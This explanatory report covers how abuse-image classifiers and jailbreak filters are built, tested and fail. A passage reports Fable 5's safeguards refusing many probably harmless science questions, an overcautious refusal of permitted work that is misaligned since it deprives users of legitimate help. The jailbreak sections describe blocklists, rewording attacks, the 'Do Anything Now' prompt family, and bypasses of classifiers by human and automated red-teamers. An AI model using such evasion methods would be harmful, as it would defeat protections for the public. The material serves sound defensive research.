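Developers need labelled examples to train a classifier. They can collect these themselves for spam or violent films, but only authorised bodies, such as some hotlines, may hold abuse images.

Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, describe one way round this. They worked with Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline whose staff had labelled thousands of images, mostly from reports by internet users. The researchers ran their programs on an isolated server and received only combined results. They never saw the illegal images, so they couldn't examine individual mistakes to find their causes. They also had to assume that some of the labels were wrong.

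When the researchers tested an early version on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, it flagged people eating, close-ups of hands and rooms with beds. The hotline's collection contained too few ordinary pictures for the classifier to learn that these things are harmless. Those errors disappeared after the researchers added everyday photographs to the training data. The improved classifier still got about one COCO picture in 125 wrong, a rate that would produce thousands of errors a day on a service that handles millions of pictures daily.

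Developers without access to a hotline could train on adult pornography instead, which is legal to hold in many countries. When Gutfeter and colleagues trained a classifier only on adult pornography and everyday photographs, it correctly labeled 71.0% of the hotline's images as explicit or not explicit. About 64% of those images were explicit, so labeling every image explicit would have done almost as well. A classifier trained on the hotline's own images scored 89.6%.

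*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) proposed a classifier that reads only file paths (the names of files and folders), not the pictures themselves. Developers can obtain file paths with fewer legal restrictions than images. The classifier could help an investigator search a hard drive, but it would be little use for checking a picture that a model has just made, because no user has named the file yet.

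A deployed classifier scores each new picture, and the operator decides what happens to those above the threshold. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) considers it reasonable to remove a picture automatically when it matches a known abuse image. Because classifiers raise more false alarms, the paper says they may only be able to refer pictures to moderators, and it warns that a picture can spread while it waits for review. Google's Content Safety API, a classifier that OpenAI recommends to developers, gives each item a priority for review, so moderators who cannot review everything can still start with the most likely cases.

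The reviewers' decisions can serve as labels for the next version of the classifier, but they are biased. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), its experts review possible abuse only when a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers in such a system see the classifier's false alarms but not the images it missed. A company that retrained on their decisions would reduce its false alarms but learn little about its misses unless it added examples from another source, such as reports from users or hotlines.

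### Judging age and sexual content separately

Many designs split the task between two models. One estimates whether a picture shows a child, the other whether it is sexually explicit, and the system flags the picture only if both results are positive. Gutfeter and colleagues planned their system this way. Developers can train the age model on lawful pictures, and a reviewer can see which model caused a mistake.

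The design protects two large groups of lawful pictures. A family photograph gets flagged only if the second model wrongly considers it explicit, and adult pornography only if the first model mistakes an adult for a child. The price is that an abuse image gets through if either model fails. If the age model recognises a share a of the children and the other model a share s of the explicit pictures, and their errors are independent, then

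share of abuse images caught = a × s.

Two models that each catch 90% would together catch 81%.

Recognising children automatically is difficult, even in ordinary pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways of finding such pictures so that developers could remove them from an image model's training data. One of the best methods, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35.0% of those that didn't. Only about a third of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

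Such a method may be acceptable for cleaning training data, where a false alarm means the developer loses one picture. As half of an abuse filter, it would be a poor safeguard for adults if it made as many errors on explicit pictures as on ordinary ones. The test did not examine whether it does. Pictures of people close to 18 are likely to be the hardest to classify. Even the IWF's assessors often struggle with them, and a model can hardly learn a clear boundary from labels that experts find hard to assign.

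The second model also has difficult cases, because nudity is not the same as sexual content. Gutfeter and colleagues tested a detector that detects only nudity and concluded that it can support a classifier but not replace one. About 9% of the lawful pictures in the hotline's collection contained the kind of nudity the detector targets, including photographs of children bathing and of nudist beaches. Some of the illegal pictures contained none. A filter that relied on nudity alone would therefore flag some lawful family photographs and miss some abuse.

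### What 90% accuracy means for a filter

Gutfeter and colleagues tested their classifiers on 7,688 of the hotline's images. They trained and tested each classifier ten times, each time holding back a different set of about a fifth of the images for testing. They also removed near-duplicates, because otherwise a classifier could have scored well by matching test images to near-copies in its training data, much as a perceptual hash matches copies of known images. Their preferred version classified 90.17% of the images correctly.

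That figure covers only the detection of sexual content. A complete system would also have to judge age, and would probably make more mistakes. However, the test was unusually hard, because nearly half of the lawful images contained nudity or mild erotic content, whereas most pictures on an ordinary service contain neither.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Gutfeter and colleagues didn't report how many more images their classifier would miss with a stricter one, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose that the scores of harmless pictures form a bell curve, and those of forbidden pictures form another of the same width further up the scale. If the averages of the two curves are d standard deviations apart, and the threshold is z standard deviations above the average for harmless pictures, then

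share of forbidden pictures caught = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on both groups has a d of about 2.56.

| Harmless pictures flagged | Forbidden pictures caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% |

The table doesn't forecast any product's performance, because real scores don't form perfect bell curves and everyday pictures are easier to tell apart from forbidden ones than the hotline's lawful images were. But it illustrates why a "90% accurate" classifier can be useful for sorting a hotline's queue and nearly useless for blocking pictures automatically.

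A related kind of classifier, which tries to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, shows a similar trade-off. On the hardest test set in *REALIS* (2026), at the usual threshold of 0.5, these detectors caught an average of 44.7% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged about 16% of the real ones. Results varied widely between detectors. One flagged fewer than one real picture in 2,000 but caught only 12% of the generated ones, while another flagged 59% of the real pictures.

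The cautious detector was better than its 12% suggests. Given one generated and one real picture, it would score the generated one higher about 81% of the time, but almost all its scores for both kinds were below 0.5. Its operator could catch more generated pictures by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms. A difference between two products at their default settings may therefore reflect their thresholds more than how well they distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

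### AI-generated images, boys and medical photographs

A classifier trained on photographs may or may not do worse on generated images. Gutfeter and colleagues give no separate results for AI-generated images, and *REALIS* measures whether a detector can recognise a generated image, not whether a filter can recognise abuse in one.

Whether an abuse image is AI-generated often makes no difference to a filter, which has to block it either way. But the police need to know, because a real child may be in danger. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that checking takes time away from urgent cases. People can no longer rely on appearance to tell the difference. IWF analysts used to recognise many generated images by their polished look, but in 2025 they also found ones as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs.

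Of the people marked in the hotline's images, 45% were girls and only 3% were boys. Gutfeter and colleagues included some boys in each test round, but they don't give a separate error rate for them. With so few examples, the classifier could miss boys more often than girls without much effect on its overall score. Adding confirmed AI-generated images to the training data would not correct the imbalance, because 97% of those the IWF recorded in 2025 depicted girls.

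The hotline has a label for lawful child nudity but none for medical pictures, so its data can't show how often the classifier would flag a photograph that a parent took to show a doctor.

### Checking uploads and checking what the model makes

OpenAI checks uploads with both hash lists and a classifier, and has found ChatGPT users uploading abuse material and asking the model to describe it. Its hash lists include images that its own child-safety team has flagged, so after the classifier catches a new image, hash matching can catch later uploads of it.

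A generated picture will rarely be on a list of known abuse images, but the company running the model also has the written request, any picture the user supplied, and the earlier conversation. Refusing a request is better than catching an illegal picture after the model has created it.

A service has to check the finished picture or video as well as the request, because two inputs that are harmless separately can produce something forbidden together. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark for video generators that consists of such combinations of text and pictures. A filter that reads only the text would probably let these combinations through.

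Developers who build on someone else's model can easily leave out this last check by mistake. OpenAI offers them a free moderation model that accepts text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so a developer who runs generated images through it gets no score for that category. OpenAI tells developers that the moderation model is no substitute for a dedicated detector.

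In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 with hostile prompts, the filters blocked about 20 attempts for every forbidden picture that got through. They therefore stopped about 95% of what they should have stopped, or less if some of the blocked attempts were harmless. The prompts were aimed at forbidden images in general, so the test doesn't measure how well the service detects child abuse imagery. OpenAI itself produced both these results and those it published for its abuse-image classifier, without outside evaluation.

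Many smaller services appear to have much weaker checks. Mai and colleagues report an audit in which researchers asked 155 face-swapping services for nude images. About 70% complied, and 30% had a safeguard that led to a refusal.

### Why outsiders can rarely test these systems

A tester needs abuse images to measure how often a classifier misses them, and has to try generating them to find out whether an image generator can. Possessing such images and trying to generate them are both crimes in most places unless the law makes an exception, so universities and independent laboratories can't run the kind of test they run on other filters.

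OpenAI says companies in the United States may not test their models with such material, even if it is simulated. Mai and colleagues describe a somewhat narrower federal rule, under which an AI-generated image is illegal if it shows an identifiable real child, can't be distinguished from a picture of a real child, or is obscene. Testers could still break this narrower rule, since they can't be sure in advance what a model will produce. Texas and Tennessee have banned AI tools made for creating abuse imagery, and Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testing in federal or state law. OpenAI has supported a bill in New York that would protect companies that work on detecting the material.

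Britain has gone further, at least in legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government create a legal defence for organisations it authorises to test whether a technology can produce abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images of adults. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, listed AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the government could also permit organisations to possess abuse-image generators in order to study them.

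The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it has no practical effect until the government makes regulations under it. A minister told the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve these regulations and that testers would work under "strict mandatory operational safeguards", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that the defence was not yet operational. Once it is, it will permit tests but not require them, and the IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results.

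Researchers have also looked for ways to test a model without generating images. Mai and colleagues describe one method for websites that host downloadable models and the small add-on files that specialise them. It feeds random noise through a model with an add-on, records the activity inside the network and uses a classifier to judge from that activity whether the add-on was made for abuse imagery. A website could check every upload this way without creating anything illegal. Mai and colleagues note that researchers still have to show that such methods work on other kinds of model and against people who try to evade them.

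Most researchers instead use legal stand-ins, such as adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on a stand-in may not carry over to real abuse images. Gutfeter and colleagues provide a clear example in the Polish experiments, where they tested two of their classifiers on both adult pornography and the hotline's images.

| Training data | Accuracy on adult pornography test | Accuracy on hotline images |
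|---|---|---|
| Hotline images | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Adult pornography and everyday photographs | 79.4% | 71.0% |

A researcher with access only to the adult test would have chosen the second classifier, which was far worse at the task that mattered.

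## Known jailbreak prompts and classifiers for new ones

Researchers can test jailbreak filters far more freely than filters for abuse images, because they can lawfully collect and share jailbreak prompts. They have tested blocklists of exact strings, searches for prompts that resemble stored attacks, and trained classifiers.

### Blocklists

A blocklist stores the text of known jailbreaks, or a distinctive phrase from each, and the filter checks whether a new prompt contains any of them. Like exact lookups for copied text, this check takes almost no compute. Harmless prompts rarely contain a long passage from the list, unless someone is quoting a jailbreak to discuss it.

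Blocklists are useful because many people copy jailbreaks instead of writing their own. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) notes that the "Do Anything Now" family of prompts spread widely on forums such as Reddit. An operator can block word-for-word copies as soon as someone adds the text to the list, without training anything. But changing one word of the listed phrase avoids a match.

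Operators can cover more versions of a known jailbreak prompt with regular expressions, which are patterns that match several forms of a phrase. For example, one pattern can match both "colour" and "color". But somebody still has to foresee the variations, and a pattern loose enough to cover many of them will also match some harmless prompts.

### Why rewording is cheap

A known jailbreak prompt is easier to disguise than a listed photograph. Anyone who can write can reword the prompt, and the new version only has to produce the same response from the model. A disguised photograph has to stay recognisable, and it may take software to find a change that alters the fingerprint enough to avoid a match.

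If a twelve-word sentence has four acceptable choices for each word, a writer can produce 4^12 versions, or about 17 million. Changing the word order or translating the sentence adds many more.

An attacker who heavily disguises a prompt may get past a filter but receive a worse answer, because the model still has to understand the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how two kinds of disguise affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Because the two results differ so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

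### Searching for similar prompts

A similarity search compares meanings instead of exact words. The operator stores an embedding of each known attack. When a new prompt x arrives, the filter computes its embedding f(x) and finds the most similar embedding c in the stored list C:

s(x) = max cos(f(x), c) over all c in C.

It blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold. The rule has the same form as the one for perceptual hashes, except that it requires a high similarity instead of a small distance.

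*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends this method because operators can add new attacks without retraining a model, and because it can recognise paraphrased attacks and attacks in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) measured how well it does so. They stored 13,811 English jailbreak prompts, each as 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, the list takes up only about 57 MB, so most of the computing resources go to embedding each new prompt.

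They tested the search on four public collections, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that their main embedding model caught when they limited false positives to 1%.

| Collection | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
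| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The search worked well in every language on safe-guard-prompt-injection, where most attacks follow familiar templates. The prompts in JailbreakBench and Aegis are more varied, and many follow no jailbreak template, so few stored jailbreaks resemble them. The low figure for prompt-injection-safety is more surprising because the stored attacks came from the same collection. Many of its harmless prompts probably also resembled stored attacks, so the researchers would have needed a strict threshold.

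A longer list doesn't solve this problem and, as with hash lists, produces more false matches. In another test on prompt-injection-safety, with a much looser threshold, a quarter of the list caught 94.8% of the English attacks and flagged 63.2% of the harmless prompts. The full list caught 98.1% of the attacks but flagged 80.1% of the harmless prompts.

Summarising a prompt before searching can reduce the effect of its wording. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), a program extracts the "essence" of the attack and compares it with stored essences. If nothing is similar enough, the system classifies the prompt directly.

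### Searches and classifiers on the same prompts

Galinkin and Sablotny, of the chip company NVIDIA, compared a similarity search with trained classifiers on the same prompts. Their search stored both jailbreaks and harmless prompts and gave each new prompt the label of the nearest stored one. They trained a neural network on the same embeddings that the search used. They also trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on different embeddings, and tested PromptGuard, a public detector from Meta.

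| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored prompt | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Neural network, same embeddings | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Random forest, different embeddings | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| PromptGuard | 19.7% | 12.2% |

The search and the neural network performed almost equally well. The random forest flagged far fewer harmless prompts than the search but missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks. It had the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of jailbreaks caught, but an operator more worried about missed attacks might prefer the search.

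The random forest's results also depended a lot on where the prompts came from. On JailbreakHub, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, while PromptGuard flagged 50.7% of the harmless prompts. But most of the random forest's training data came from the same research project as JailbreakHub, so it may have been trained on some of the test prompts. On ToxicChat, which other researchers compiled, it missed 81.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 18.7% for PromptGuard. A classifier trained on a narrow set of examples can therefore miss almost as many new attacks as a list of known prompts does.

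*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) suggests that the embeddings matter more than the final classification step. Once the embeddings had been trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, a filter that only measured distances to stored prototypes was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a classifier on two benchmarks and 1.76 points less accurate on a third. Like NeuralHash, this filter uses a lookup that depends on a network already trained to recognize which items belong together.

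### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to make its classifiers cover new attacks by generating a wide range of training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the process.

Staff begin by writing a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories help stop the classifier from blocking chemistry in general.

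A language model without safety training then writes requests for each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. The researchers add harmless requests written by contractors and train two classifiers, both language models, on the whole collection.

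The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Users can start reading immediately because the classifier doesn't need the complete answer to check it.

Stopping an answer is final, so one high score is enough to block the rest. To reflect this, the researchers gradually change how they calculate the score during training. If z_t is the classifier's raw output at token t, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, the score is

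p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max σ(z_s) over all s ≤ t.

The weight ω starts at 0, so each token is scored separately, which keeps training stable. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, after which the score is the highest probability so far in the answer. Training compares the score at every token with the label of the complete answer.

The best-known results come from two versions of the system. About 183 active human testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject. None of their 113 reports contained a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected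 model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a usable product.

The more practical version covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automatically generated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the resulting classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

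In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a system with classifiers meant to block chemical-weapons requests. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to attack than a real product because participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

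### A cheap check before an expensive one

The original classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, so they could miss an exchange that was harmful only when read as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the safeguard use 50% more compute, so they added a first check that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

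If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the full classifier costs c₂, and the first check passes on a share f of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂.

In the first version of this cascade, the lighter classifier used a third as much compute as the full one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. On average, the cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything.

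The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a score from numbers that the protected model already produces while writing its answer. Probing every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier, so the first check adds almost no compute. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. Average compute therefore fell to roughly 5.5% of c₂, about an eighth of the previous version's.

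The full system refused 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on to the second check. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second check, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

For the exchanges it examines, the system combines both scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, this combination worked better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

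The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Cost of the safeguard | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
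| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the separate classifiers, they would have found about 3.7. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system during its 1,736 hours of testing, though experts working outside the reward programme had found some for the cascade of two classifiers.

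Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and that its 0.05% refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's. That comparison uses the earlier figure of 0.38%, which measured the increase in refusals in a small sample for a system that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the reduction is about a third.

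### Rapid Response: from a few attacks to a retrained filter

A company can't foresee every jailbreak when it trains a classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well filters can adapt after someone notices a new jailbreak. The method starts with a few observed attacks, as a blocklist does, but uses them to generate training examples.

For each attack strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants that kept the approach but changed the harmful request. The researchers used these variants and harmless prompts to update five defences. For one defence, a language model wrote regular expressions and discarded any that matched known harmless prompts. Another was a simple classifier trained on embeddings. The most successful was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta.

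They tested the defences on six attack strategies and three language models. After one example of each strategy, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6% on average, and that of variants unlike the training data by 93.6%. The regular expressions also reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by more than 93%, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar variants than fine-tuning did.

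Training on all the generated examples reduced the average success rate of attacks against the fine-tuned classifier from 12% to about 1.3% across familiar and unfamiliar variants. Success rates against the regular expressions and the embedding classifier only roughly halved when the generated examples were used.

Fine-tuning hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts. This result may be slightly better than it would be on other prompts, because the harmless training and test prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, WildChat. The "unfamiliar" attacks were new versions of strategies that the filter had already encountered, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter would handle an entirely new strategy. Someone also has to notice the first successful attack, and by then it may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

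### Retraining in practice

Later studies support regular retraining. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a detector trained once, on the first month of data, with one retrained every week. With false positives limited to 0.1%, the detector trained once missed about 4.2% of later jailbreaks, while the one retrained weekly missed 0.3%. The weekly detector did just as well when it learned from its own predictions instead of the correct labels.

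Retraining could make a filter worse at recognising older attacks, but *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that its classifier still had a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts after learning new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. Its developers added both new jailbreak techniques and new categories of harmful content, because a filter can fail on either.

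Anthropic had to retrain a classifier quickly in June 2026, after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of its new model, Claude Fable 5, and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only that technique, and the new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass revealed little that was dangerous.

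Fable 5's classifiers also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had deliberately set a wide "safety margin". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards must have intervened on at least 37% of the questions.

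In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to a less capable model instead of Fable 5 after the change. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but didn't publish how many it missed before and after retraining.

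### What outside testers have found

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found jailbreaks for every system they examined. The time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, so Davies credits the increase to work on safeguards.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI describes the Anthropic system as the one tested for 3,700 hours in the public demo, so the result may not apply to the newer cascade.

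The attack took months to develop and needed more than 600,000 queries against each system, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. They would probably have banned an ordinary account after repeated flags. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, since improving a classifier that judges each exchange separately may not be enough. Both companies have added defences against this attack.

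The research organisation FAR.AI tested four newer models in mid-2026, counting a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The tests measured each system as a whole, so they don't show how much of the difference came from classifiers.

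Improvements in one area may not carry over to others. With expert guidance, testers found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 but none in the newer Grok 4.5. In every other area, they found at least about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

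## False alarms, human review and the legal weight of a match

Abuse images make up a tiny share of uploads, so even a filter that rarely flags a harmless picture can raise far more false alarms than it finds real cases.

Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) gives a rough idea of the base rate. In the first half of 2026, Thorn's tools processed about 1.1 trillion files and flagged 1,399,479 as suspected abuse material, or about 1.3 per million. This rate differs from the true prevalence because some of the flagged files were probably harmless, the tools must have missed some abuse material, and the 86 companies that use them are not a random sample of the internet. But Microsoft's figures for 2024 are of the same order of magnitude, at about 26,000 items among 9.6 billion, or 2.7 per million.

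### 100 million uploads

Suppose a service receives 100 million uploads, of which 130 (1.3 per million) are abuse material. Suppose also a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless uploads and a hash matcher wrongly flags one in ten million.

Both error rates are assumptions. The classifier's assumed rate is lower than that of the Polish hotline's classifier, which got roughly 0.8% of everyday photographs wrong. The matcher's assumed rate is between the three in 100 million that Apple measured and the one in a million that Apple assumed to be safe.

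If π is the base rate, r the share of real items that a filter catches and f its false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The table assumes that both filters catch everything they should (r = 1).

| | Classifier | Matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless uploads flagged (assumed rate) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 10 |
| Real items flagged | 130 | 130 |
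| Precision | 0.13% | 93% |

Only about one in 770 of the classifier's flags is correct. For half of them to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.3 per million.

The last column overstates the matcher's performance, because the matcher can find only what is on its list. If half of the 130 items are listed, it finds 65 and its precision falls to 87%, which is still high. Only the classifier can find the other 65, and it raises about 1,500 false alarms for each item it finds.

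### How the errors grow

A matcher's false alarms depend on the number of uploads N, the number of listed codes M and the chance c that two unrelated pictures match:

false matches ≈ N × M × c.

If the list in the example doubles in length, the ten false matches become 20, even if nobody uploads anything more.

A classifier has no list, so its false alarms depend on how much harmless material it checks and what that material looks like. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of harmless picture, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the classifier's error rates on them, then

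false alarms = N × (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …).

Suppose that 1% of the uploads are family pictures of children at the beach or in the bath, and that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of those and 0.08% of everything else. That makes about 99,000 false alarms, 20,000 of them from family pictures. If the share of family pictures doubles in the summer holidays, the total rises to about 118,000, even though the number of uploads and the classifier haven't changed. A company can see a similar jump when it launches its service in a new country or adds a feature that attracts a different kind of picture.

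A single wrong entry on the list can also cause many false alarms. If someone lists a popular picture by mistake, the matcher will flag every copy of it.

### What human review costs

The usual remedy is for a person to check each flagged item before the company acts. At 30 seconds per item, the matcher's 140 flags take 70 minutes to review. The classifier's flags take more than 830 hours, so a service that received 100 million uploads every day would need about 104 full-time reviewers.

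Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless pictures, the classifier still leads to about 1,000 false reports alongside at most 130 correct ones. The real error rate could be higher, because a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless pictures for each illegal one may stop paying close attention.

Review also intrudes on privacy. In the example, strangers would look at 100,000 lawful pictures, and the ones a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake are pictures of naked or partly dressed children that parents never meant anyone outside the family to see.

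American law gives companies a reason to report doubtful cases. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) explains that US providers don't have to search for abuse material but must report it when they become aware of it, and that the law limits their liability when they report it. A company may therefore risk less by reporting an innocent customer than by failing to report a guilty one.

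### Requiring several matches

Another remedy is to act only when an account has several flagged items, as Apple planned to do with an initial threshold of 30. Apple's design enforced this limit with threshold secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a key into pieces, so the limit didn't depend on employees following a rule. Apple would have needed 30 pieces to rebuild the key and open the vouchers for the matching photos, and any fewer would have revealed nothing.

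The same idea can help a much less accurate filter. Suppose a million people each upload 1,000 harmless photos, and a classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each photo, independently of the others. About 632,000 people would have at least one flagged photo. Only about 3,600 would have five or more, and probably none would have ten.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a classifier that wrongly flags one picture of a child in the bath will probably flag similar ones. A threshold on the number of flagged images therefore protects people with ordinary holiday albums much better than it protects parents of small children.

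Waiting for several matches also lets some offenders through. Under Apple's plan, someone with 29 listed images would have gone unnoticed. The method suits photo libraries, which people build up over years, better than image generators, where a user may need only one uploaded picture to make new abuse imagery. A US company that can see each match also has less freedom to wait for more, because it has a duty to report.

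### A father's photographs and the limits of appeals

The best-documented wrongful report involved a classifier. Kashmir Hill described the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco, photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account.

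Hash matching could not have found these pictures because they were new. Hill attributed the flag to the AI tool that Google introduced in 2018 to find previously unseen abuse images.

Human review didn't prevent the mistake. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. They also objected to a video in the account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Google reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained his search history, messages and files with a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because he had lost his email address and phone number along with his Google account. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account. Hill found a second father, in Texas, with a very similar story.

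These cases affect how to read error rates based on appeals, such as Meta's 0.12%. If that figure is a share of the items Meta acted on, as such figures usually are, it can't be compared with the classifier's assumed 0.1%, which is a share of all harmless uploads. In the example, 0.12% of 130 flagged items would be less than one false alarm, while 0.1% of 100 million uploads is 100,000.

The 0.12% is also better read as a minimum, because an appeals figure counts only the mistakes that users contest and the company admits. Mark would not have appeared in such a figure for Google, because his appeal failed. Neither would someone too ashamed or frightened to appeal.

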